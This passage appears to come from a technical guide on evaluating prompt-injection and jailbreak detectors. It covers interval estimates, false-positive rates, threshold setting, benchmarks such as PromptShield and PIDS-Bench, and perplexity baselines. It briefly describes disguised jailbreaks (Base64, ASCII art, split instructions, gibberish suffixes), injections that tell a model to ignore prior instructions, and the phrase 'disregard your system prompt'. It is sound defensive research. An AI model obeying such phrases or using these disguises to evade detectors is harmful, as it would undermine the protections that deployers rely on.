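A tester can avoid choosing r by resampling. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the test results, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. Drawing whole clusters preserves the dependence within each cluster. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, resamples whole cases, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. If the detector caught everything, neither estimating r nor resampling works, because the results have no variation from which to estimate r and every resample also scores 100%. The cautious fallback is to use the number of seeds as the sample size. Ten seeds with no misses give a lower bound of 74%.

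Running the same items on several models also creates clusters. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based check on the actions of an agent that manages computer networks. The check let through no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs, and the paper reports a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%. Those runs covered 80 scenarios on each of three models. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to 4.6%. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how similarly the models behave.

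### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in sampling one kind of input, but not for a change in the kind of input. The payments scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* flagged none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, so by the zero-failure formula its FPR on such carts is at most 0.3%. On 50 more varied benign texts, its FPR was 12%, with an interval of 5.6% to 23.8%. The two ranges don't overlap, but both are valid because they describe different populations. A merchant with long policy pages would care about the second.

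The same limit applies to types of disguise. A test with five types of rewrite and 100 independent seeds for each can give a tight interval for those five types. For disguises in general, it has a sample of only five, and neither the tester nor attackers choose disguises at random. The interval also doesn't account for wrong labels or scoring bugs, and a larger sample with the same faults would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

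### Forty prompts on fourteen models

*Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, a 2025 study of disguised prompts by Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, has all of these problems. The researchers took ten harmful requests from a public list and rewrote each in four ways: Base64, ASCII art, instructions split into pieces, and strings of near-gibberish added to the end. Strictly speaking, these are jailbreaks, not injections. The researchers sent the 40 prompts to 14 models and reported success rates "ranging from 0.38 to 0.52".

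The figures are averages for the four types of rewrite, each taken over all the models, so they don't show the range from the most to the least resistant model. Three of the averages come from 140 trials (ten prompts on 14 models), and the fourth comes from 120 because two models were no longer available for that test. The last column below assumes a modest correlation of r = 0.2 between different models' results on the same prompt.

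| Rewrite | Reported success | Trials | 95% Wilson interval, independent trials | Interval with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split instructions | 52% | 140 | 44–60% | 37–67% |
| Base64 | 46% | 140 | 38–54% | 31–61% |
| Text pictures | 45% | 140 | 37–53% | 31–60% |
| Added gibberish | 38% | 120 | 30–47% | 24–54% |

Base64 and text pictures are one or two trials apart, so their order isn't meaningful. The gap between 52% and 38% would be statistically significant by conventional standards if the trials were independent, but not after allowing for a correlation of r = 0.2 from shared prompts. The two rates also cover different sets of models, because the gibberish test, which produced the 38%, left out two. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted the other rewrites better than most models, so its absence probably raised the rate.

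The study presents its results as bar charts of ten responses per model for each rewrite, with no numerical ranking of models. With so few responses, most differences between models are uninformative. If one model gave in to three prompts out of ten and another to seven, a gap at least that wide would arise about 18% of the time between equally resistant models. Extreme results are more informative. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to all ten text-picture prompts, which puts its underlying rate above 74% for requests like these, while a model that refused all ten would have a rate below 26%. The charts can therefore separate the most resistant models from the least resistant, but they can't rank the models in between.

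Besides using a small sample, Nguyen and colleagues counted "unclear" and "unrelated" replies as successful attacks along with harmful ones. This raised the success rate, because two Llama models and Mistral 7B couldn't decode Base64 and answered something else. Testing ten thousand prompts would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have combined harmful replies with confused ones.

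### Comparing two detectors on the same items

A shared test set can also make a small difference between two detectors easier to confirm. In this invented example, detector A catches 90 of 100 independent attacks and detector B catches 82. With a separate set of 100 for each detector, that gap would be weak evidence of a real difference, because equally good detectors would have about a 10% chance of a gap at least that large. On a shared set, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the detectors disagree.

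| Overlap between the detectors' catches | Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Chance of a split this uneven if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches everything B does | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Each catches some that the other misses | 14 | 6 | 12% |

Both rows have the same totals, 90 and 82, so reporting only the totals hides the difference between them. The Tülu 3 comparison uses this calculation, which statisticians call McNemar's test. When there are many disagreements, b one way and c the other, a common approximation is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Shayoni and colleagues compared Spotlighting with a rule that blocks one dangerous tool outright. Two attacks led to unsafe actions only under the blocking rule and 34 only under Spotlighting, which gives 26.7.

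Some attacks are hard for every detector, and pairing the detectors' results item by item removes this shared difficulty from the noise. In a worked example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller finds that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

When there are few disagreements, the choice of test can decide whether a difference counts as significant. The exact version gave about 6% for Tülu 3's five-to-nil split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative and recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 3% for the same split. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact version below 25 disagreements. If two sound tests give results on either side of 5%, it is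 sensible to collect more items.

Trained detectors add another source of chance, because training the same detector twice gives slightly different results. Shire and Kim trained each of their detectors five times, with and without extra harmless examples that resemble attacks. For one detector, the extra examples lowered the score they were tracking by 0.071. This difference was clearly distinct from zero when the test items were resampled, but it wasn't significant across the five training runs. One of their tests couldn't have reached the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 6.25%. To find out whether a training method works, rather than just one trained copy, a tester needs more training runs as well as more test items.

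### Reporting the best of many settings

The zero-failure bound applies only if the detector's settings were fixed before the test. Developers often try many thresholds, decoding steps and prompts on the same small set and report the best result. Suppose every setting has a true detection rate of 85%. A single setting has about a 4% chance of catching 20 of 20. If the developer tries 20 settings and their results are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one catches all 20. Results on shared items aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 4%.

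Rankings involve many comparisons even when nobody tunes anything. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover all 36 pairs of models, including those that nobody reports. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were each about one percentage point. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the models question by question, and a paired test might have separated some of them. Still, if a test with 14,042 questions can leave the order of neighbouring models uncertain, a few dozen disguised prompts won't establish the order of detectors that score within a few points of each other.

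Repeated attempts at one attack have a similar effect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Sending unchanged requests several times produced an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a model judged the answers. Success rates should therefore be reported with the number of attempts.

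Splitting the data by seed avoids the problem if the developer runs only the chosen version on the held-out seeds, and only once. If the developer has already used all the data, a rougher correction is to divide the 5% by the number of settings tried. For the best of 20 settings, the zero-failure formula then uses 0.25%, which reduces the lower bound for 20 catches out of 20 from 86% to 74%. This requires an honest count of the settings tried, which announcements rarely include.

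## Measuring false alarms

Real traffic contains so few attacks that even a small FPR can make most alarms false. Suppose an application handles a million inputs and 100 of them contain injections. That is one in 10,000, or ten times the rate in the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% FPR catches 95 of the injections. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, or 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is a real injection.

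| FPR | Injections caught (of 100) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate, π, is the share of inputs that really are attacks. With a detection rate d and an FPR f,

precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, false alarms make up most of the denominator of precision, so a better detection rate hardly raises it. A detector that caught all 100 injections at a 1% FPR would have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises precision about ninefold. In this example, the FPR would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm for every 10,500 benign inputs, for half the alarms to be genuine.

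Shire and Kim did the same calculation for the detectors they trained. The best one was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that developers often adapt for classification. Its precision was 89% if one input in ten was an attack, 43% if one in 100 was, and 7% if one in 1,000 was.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If people review the alarms, precision determines how much of their time is wasted. At a minute each, 9,999 false alarms take about 167 hours to review, roughly a month of one person's work. If the application blocks whatever the detector flags, the FPR is more useful, because it is the share of users' harmless requests that fail. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

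### One task, many checks

An FPR usually refers to a single input, but a user's task may involve many. If each check has an FPR of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N checks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if a defence with a 1% FPR checks 20 tool outputs per task, about 18% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on AgentDojo. The benchmark includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls with no injection and no language model and recorded the 339 outputs from 97 tasks. These outputs can't contain an attack, so any flag is a false alarm. ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, flagged 30.1% of them, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard, another detector, flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.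 Its errors fell in fewer tasks, so the rate per output doesn't fully determine how many tasks a detector stops. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

Some detectors raise few false alarms. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped 2.1% of the tasks, and a Horizon-Labs detector trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses would have stopped none.

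Long documents cause the same problem. Many detectors read only a limited amount of text at once, so developers split a document into overlapping windows and flag it if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% FPR per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window. Both figures assume independent errors. Overlapping windows share text, so the real rate would be lower than 98%, but it would still grow with length. In the paper's tests, the FPR at a fixed threshold rose with document length while the AUC stayed high.

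Combining detectors also increases false alarms. *WAInjectBench*, a 2025 benchmark of detectors for web agents, combined several text detectors and found that the combination's false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors tended to flag different pieces of harmless text.

### Setting the threshold first

A tester can account for the base-rate problem by first choosing a false positive rate and then measuring how many attacks the detector catches at that rate.

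1. Choose a target FPR from the number of false alarms the application can tolerate. If it receives 10,000 inputs a day and staff can check ten alarms, the target is 0.1%.
2. Collect benign inputs that the detector hasn't trained on, and score them. This is the validation set.
3. Set the threshold so that only the target share of the validation set scores above it. With 10,000 benign inputs and a target of 0.1%, it goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.
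4. Leave the threshold alone and run the detector on a separate test set. Report the detection rate and the FPR on that set, which will rarely equal the target exactly.

The last two steps need different data, because a threshold chosen on the test set also fits that set's chance outliers. In deployment, developers have to choose a threshold before they see the traffic.

The validation set must also be large enough for the target FPR, and low targets need thousands of benign inputs. *PVDetector* (2026) properly separates setting thresholds from testing. It sets each threshold on 100 random benign queries, allowing an FPR of at most 1%, and tests on the remaining queries. But the lowest threshold that flags only one query in 100 has about a 40% chance of having a true FPR above 2%.

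Akinrele and Gowda (2026) had only 41 benign inputs in the validation set for *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.4%. They used that set to choose a general-purpose threshold and read the detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR from the ROC curve. One of their test sets has 40 benign inputs, so "detection at 1% FPR" on that set means detection with no false alarms.

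### PromptShield and its successors

Jacob and colleagues published PromptShield in January 2025. They believed they were the first to choose thresholds for injection detectors by fixing a low false positive rate (FPR), and later papers cite them for this approach.

PromptShield distinguishes two places where a detector might run. An application developer can put it in front of one application, where every input has a similar structure. A model provider can put it in front of the model, where it also receives ordinary chatbot conversations. There is a great deal of this chat traffic, and nearly all of it is free of injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. PromptShield includes chat requests for this reason.

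The researchers made most of the injections by adding a new instruction to harmless data. Some injections append the instruction, some first tell the model to ignore what came before, and some include a fake answer to the original task so that the model moves on to the new instruction. Others combine these methods. The training and evaluation sets use different source datasets and different linking phrases. The researchers also checked, as well as they could, that the training data of three rival detectors didn't overlap with the evaluation set.

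Jacob and colleagues evaluated the detectors on about 24,000 items. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta concluded that PromptGuard, the first version of its detector, generalised well to new kinds of data, and Jacob and colleagues quote a detection rate of 71% at a 1% FPR from that paper. On PromptShield, PromptGuard's detection rate was 22.8% at a 2.9% FPR with the default threshold of 0.5. To bring the FPR down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and detection fell to 12.8%.

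Meta's 71% figure may well have been right for Meta's data. PromptGuard also has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and Jacob and colleagues counted only the "jailbreak" label because PromptGuard's developers told them it was closer to what PromptShield calls an injection. Even so, the 71% figure was far off for this benchmark.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
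|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa model | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 0% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a 1% FPR. At 0.1%, PromptGuard catches more. Because the ranking depends on the FPR chosen, a claim of good performance "at low FPR" means little without the exact rate. Detectors with similar AUCs can also differ widely at a fixed FPR. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield has an AUC of 0.976 and a version built on Google's FLAN-T5-base has 0.971, but at a 1% FPR the DeBERTa version catches 43.2% of attacks and the FLAN-T5 version catches 70.7%.

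Even with 24,000 items, at most 24 benign inputs lie above the threshold at a 0.1% FPR, so the result depends on those few inputs. Neither ProtectAI detector had a usable threshold that reached the lowest target FPR of 0.05%.

Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds for their own detector and its rivals on the evaluation data. They acknowledge that they should have used the validation set, and they recommend that others do so. Because they used the same rule for every detector, the large gaps in the table would probably remain with validation-set thresholds, but the absolute detection rates are somewhat too high. Liu (2026) also set thresholds on the evaluation data and says that this favours the detectors.

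Reporting detection at a fixed FPR has since become common, though usually at looser targets. *PVDetector* allows 1%, the preferred metric in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* is recall at 5%, and Akinrele and Gowda go up to 10%. In the million-input example, a 5% FPR would mean about 50,000 false alarms. Targets are looser partly because test sets are small. One of Liu's main sets has 585 benign outputs, enough to estimate detection at 1% FPR but not at 0.1%.

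Detectors have improved as well. On that set, the first PromptGuard caught 9.5% of injections at a 1% FPR, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and the Horizon-Labs detector caught 82.2%. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on its agent defences, measures false alarms by their effect on the agent's work. The share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0% with Prompt Guard 2, and to 43.1% with a slower check that uses a large model to judge the agent's behaviour.

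### Trigger words and NotInject

A low FPR on everyday text can hide frequent errors on hard benign inputs, which are harmless but resemble attacks. A detector that has learned surface patterns may flag an input because of a single word, such as "ignore". In one example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code, and ProtectAI v2 labels the question an injection.

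Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this bias. They compared word frequencies in a collection of injections and a collection of ordinary requests, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no particular connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining words to write 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers ran a second check with the model, then read every sentence to make sure it was harmless.

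| Detector | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Attacks caught in two other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, gets a nearly perfect score but misses most attacks, so readers need both the false-alarm and detection columns to judge a detector.

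To find biases in their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged was a false alarm. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose slightly.

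However, the same model generated both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt, so InjecGuard was trained on text very similar to the test. It has done less well elsewhere. It was later renamed PIGuard, the detector that flagged the password message, and Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard return identical scores.

Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its LLaDA-Guard. IBM's Granite guard flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.8%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.6%). Even with no false alarms on all 339 sentences, a model's true FPR on inputs of this kind could be as high as about 0.9%.

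Using NotInject as the benign half of a test can greatly change a detector's result. Akinrele and Gowda paired its 339 sentences with 339 injections and ran ProtectAI v2 on them. At a 1% FPR, which allows three false alarms, the detector caught none of the attacks, so at least four harmless sentences must have scored as high as the highest-scoring attack. At a 5% FPR, it caught one attack. On a larger benchmark with more conventional benign prompts, it had the best detection rates at both FPRs among the models they compared. A detection rate at 1% FPR is therefore incomplete unless the tester also says which benign inputs they used.

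### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim published PIDS-Bench in September 2026 to test detectors on several kinds of input without averaging the results into one score. Besides the main test split and the 405 obfuscated attacks, it has four further sets:

- **Hard benign:** 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks.
- **Domain shift:** 2,000 inputs, half of them attacks, from medicine, law, finance and programming.
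- **Structural shift:** 1,998 inputs, half of them attacks, in unfamiliar formats.
- **Balanced subtypes:** 2,297 inputs, nearly all from the main test split, which give rarer kinds of attack more weight.

Shire and Kim took 872 of the hard benign prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. They selected prompts that mentioned security, system prompts, instructions or related topics, without checking whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves, 75 in each of eight categories such as security education, attack analysis and harmless role-play.

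A flagged input is a false alarm only if it is harmless, so the researchers audited the labels. One of them reviewed a random sample of 200 hard benign prompts and confirmed 197 as clearly benign. A second person labelled the same 200 without seeing the first set of labels or any detector's output, and disagreed on one. Even if the three prompts the first reviewer didn't confirm are all wrongly labelled, they make up 1.5% of the sample, far too few to explain the rates below. Both reviewers worked on the project, so an outside audit would be stronger.

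The researchers trained three detectors on the main corpus. The simplest counts words and word pairs (logistic regression on "TF-IDF" features), and the other two adapt the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested four existing classifiers without retraining them. The table uses each one's default threshold. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which equals 1 for a perfect detector.

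| Detector | F1 on main test split | Obfuscated attacks caught | Hard benign flagged | Reformatted benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (trained) | 0.966 | 96.5% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 0.983 | 98.8% | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 0.988 | 98.7% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 90.6% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
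| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 32.4% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 48.4% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

A small obfuscation benchmark would report only the third column, where the three trained detectors catch between 96.5% and 98.8% of the disguised attacks. But these detectors also wrongly flag between 38% and 47% of the hard benign prompts, compared with 5.1%, 2.5% and 1.2% of the ordinary benign inputs in the main test split.

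The last column comes from the structural-shift set. Shire and Kim took hard benign prompts and wrapped them in JSON (a standard data format), padded them with other text, or put a line in front that imitates a system prompt. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72%, 80% and 92% of these respectively. The imitation system prompt may have made some prompts genuinely suspicious, and the researchers advise caution about the 92% figure. But wrapping a prompt in JSON doesn't change its meaning, and tools often return data as JSON.

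Subject matter also affected the errors. The word-count detector flagged 25% of the legal texts and none of the medical ones. DistilBERT flagged about as many legal texts on average, but the rate varied widely between training runs. Its worst failure was on programming, where it caught only 43.5% of attacks.

#### Why a different threshold doesn't help

Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on each of the three trained detectors in all five training runs, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 hard benign prompts from public sources. A 10% limit is already generous for a filter that blocks requests, but no threshold met both conditions for any detector in any run. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-count detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

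The distribution of scores explains the failure. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the hard benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. The detector scores these false alarms as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets many attacks through. Recalibrating the scores to better match true probabilities doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the order of the inputs.

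Yet when the benign inputs are ordinary, DeBERTa passes the test that Jacob and colleagues recommend. It caught 98.4% of the attacks in the main test split at a 1% false positive rate.

The words that pushed the word-count detector's score towards "injection" included "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "hidden". Such words are common in honest questions about security, and the detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. The two neural detectors don't show which words affected their scores, so Shire and Kim offer the same explanation for them only as a hypothesis.

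#### Extra training examples

The researchers then added 419 harmless, attack-like prompts to the training data. These resembled the 600 test prompts they had written, and false alarms on those test prompts nearly disappeared, with DeBERTa's rate falling from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public sources, DeBERTa's rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but that 7.1-percentage-point drop could have been random variation between training runs.

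A developer who writes a set of hard benign examples, trains on some and tests on the rest could therefore report that the false-alarm problem is solved when little has changed for real users. Varying the number of extra examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. Shire and Kim didn't try training on examples that match the public prompts, which might work better.

Phrasing accounts for part of the remaining errors. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contain instruction-like wording, such as "act as" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the others. The source of the prompts also mattered after the researchers controlled for wording. The rate was 37% for prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. All three had passed through the same topic filter.

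PIDS-Bench covers only English and single messages. Its attacks aren't revised in response to a detector, and it doesn't check whether a model would obey the ones that get through. The benign inputs in its main split are paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, and nearly 39% of the injections in its test split were generated from templates, which makes them easier to detect. Above all, the hard benign set is a stress test made of prompts chosen for their difficulty, so the 38% false-alarm rate doesn't predict how often the detector would block ordinary users.

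### Testing on the deployer's own traffic

No public benign set can provide that forecast, because the FPR depends so much on the text. Three research groups tested ProtectAI v2 on harmless inputs and measured FPRs from 0.5% to 66.9%.

| Harmless inputs | Flagged by ProtectAI v2 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Public prompts on security and related topics | 8.3% | Shire and Kim |
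| Software README files | 9.8% | Liu |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | Liu |
| Purpose-written hard benign prompts | 41.0% | Shire and Kim |
| NotInject sentences | 43.4% | Li and Liu |
| Customer-service tool outputs (τ-bench) | 66.9% | Liu |

A company that tested this detector on emails and web pages would expect about one false alarm in 100 inputs. In a customer-service agent, the same detector might flag two in three harmless tool outputs. Liu found that false-positive rates on ordinary text didn't predict rates on tool outputs, although detectors with high rates on one agent benchmark's outputs tended to have high rates on the other's.

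Jacob and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect when they trained a detector only on structured application data. With the threshold set for a 0.05% FPR on that data, the FPR on chat messages was 0.32%, more than six times the target. Adding chat messages to the training data lowered this to 0.06%, but it also reduced detection on application data at the 0.05% target from 70.9% to 53.7%. A developer protecting a single application might reasonably choose the detector trained only on application data.

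The benign sample should come from the application that the detector will protect, and the tester should report the false positive rate (FPR) separately for each kind of input. The overall FPR is the average of these rates, weighted by each kind's share of traffic. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and 31% of requests that discuss security. If 2% of an application's traffic discusses security, the overall FPR is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 31%, or about 0.7%. At a security company where 20% of traffic discusses security, the overall FPR is about 6.3%. Public stress sets provide rough rates for rare kinds of input, and the deployer's logs provide each kind's share of traffic.

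For an agent that isn't in use yet, a developer can copy Liu's method of running known-good tool calls and saving the results. The saved outputs should keep the exact format the detector will receive. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in its detection rate at the same threshold. Sheltron, a 2026 detector, accepts a tag describing where its input came from. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on the τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%.

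Logs from a live application may contain real attacks, and if the tester labels every input benign, any flagged attack counts as a false alarm. If one input in 10,000 is an injection, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten. Ten extra flags hardly affect a measured FPR of 1%, but at a target of 0.01% the tester expects only ten false alarms, so the real attacks could double the measured rate. Someone has to read every flagged input before counting it as a false alarm.

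## Choosing baselines: perplexity, entropy, rules and existing detectors

A baseline is a simpler or older method run on the same test as the new one. If a trivial method does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the new method adds anything. For example, a crude rule that flags any unusual-looking text would probably come close to the announced score of 40 out of 40 with no false alarms.

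Larger tests can have the same weakness. In the PIDS-Bench results described earlier, a classifier based on word counts caught 96.5% of the obfuscated attacks, about two percentage points less than two neural detectors. *BASIS* (2026) reports almost perfect scores for its detector on every model and task in its evaluation, and calls detection "saturated" in its setting. Any other detector that scored close to 1 there would look just as good.

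A simple method can also score well because the dataset is easy. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, who work for a security vendor, reduced each prompt's word frequencies to two numbers and gave those to a linear classifier. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.96 on a public set of injections. The researchers suggest that the two classes may be easy to separate or that the attacks may lack diversity.

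### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given those before it. For a text of n tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

This is the same as multiplying the inverses of the probabilities and taking the nth root. Suppose the tokens in a four-token text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 128, and the fourth root gives a perplexity of about 3.4. If the last token is more surprising, with a probability of 1/1,024, the product is 16,384 and the perplexity is about 11.3.

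A small change in spelling can raise perplexity more than a large change in meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045.

A perplexity filter flags text that scores above a threshold. The simplest version scores the whole text, so it can miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long document. For example, a 200-token email might contain 180 tokens of ordinary prose with an average log-perplexity of 3 (a perplexity of 20) and 20 tokens of gibberish with an average of 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100). The average for the whole email is 3.6, a perplexity of only 37, so a threshold of 50 would miss it. A filter that scores the email in 20-token windows, and flags it if any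 window is above the threshold, would easily find the gibberish. It would also flag a harmless email for one strange window, such as a long serial number, so it needs its own, higher threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens, using their neighbours as context.

Researchers began using perplexity to detect attacks on language models in 2023. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks that ended in 20 tokens of gibberish, chosen by an automatic search to stop the model refusing. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter necessarily passed every request on that list. It caught at least 99% of the jailbreaks on each of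 five models.

Jain and colleagues then ran the filter on ordinary instructions from another dataset. On average, the whole-text version flagged 6.3% of them and a version with 10-token windows flagged 8.9%, with rates for individual models between 2.5% and 16%. They considered this too high for blocking and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead. It is better to set the threshold to meet a target FPR on benign inputs from the application. Accounting for text length also helps, because short texts have more erratic scores.

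### Perplexity on plain-language injections

A perplexity filter can catch gibberish because perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. But an injection in plain English can be as predictable as any other sentence. For example, "please forward this report to the address below" could appear in any office email.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against three automatic methods of attacking an email assistant. Two of the methods produced readable text, and one produced strings of unrelated tokens. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on benign emails, the filter caught 69% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and none of the readable ones. The filter worked best with windows of 20 tokens.

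*PVDetector* includes perplexity as a baseline for protecting a recipe assistant from off-topic requests. The attacks wrapped these requests, which were either general instructions or exam questions, in readable injections or optimised token strings. The ranges below cover three protected models.

| Attack | Missed, general instructions | Missed, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Readable injection | 24–78% | 94–100% |
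| Optimised tokens | 0–3% | 27–51% |

The exam questions are probably harder for the filter because they contain more ordinary text, which dilutes the odd part. The filter caught 22–76% of readable injections, perhaps partly because a language model wrote the benign queries about a single subject, so almost anything else would look unusual beside them. The filter's FPR on the test queries was 2.9%, 2.5% and 0.3% for the three models, against a target of 1%.

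Results on jailbreaks are similar. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of jailbreaks in fluent language. The filter's perplexity check flagged none of them, although 346 of the jailbreaks succeeded. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul likewise found the GPT-2 perplexities of injections and benign prompts "nearly inseparable".

The filter's false alarms come from harmless text that is hard to predict. The Google researchers warn about code, web addresses and mathematics. Identifiers such as order numbers are worse, since they aren't designed to be predictable. Text in a rarer language also tends to score high, because the model has seen less of it and the tokeniser breaks its words into more pieces. The size of this effect depends on the scoring model. GPT-2's training data was mostly English web pages, so a tester who uses it should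 expect false alarms in almost any other language. The benign set for a perplexity baseline therefore needs to include code, identifiers and every language the application's users write in.

### Entropy

Entropy is cheaper to calculate because it needs no language model. Claude Shannon's formula gives the average information per character, in bits:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the text's characters that are c, and the sum has one term for each different character. In "hello", the letters h, e and o each make up a fifth of the text and l makes up two fifths, so the entropy is 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.4 × log₂ 2.5, or 1.92 bits. Text made of one repeated character has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as a text uses more different characters and uses them more evenly.

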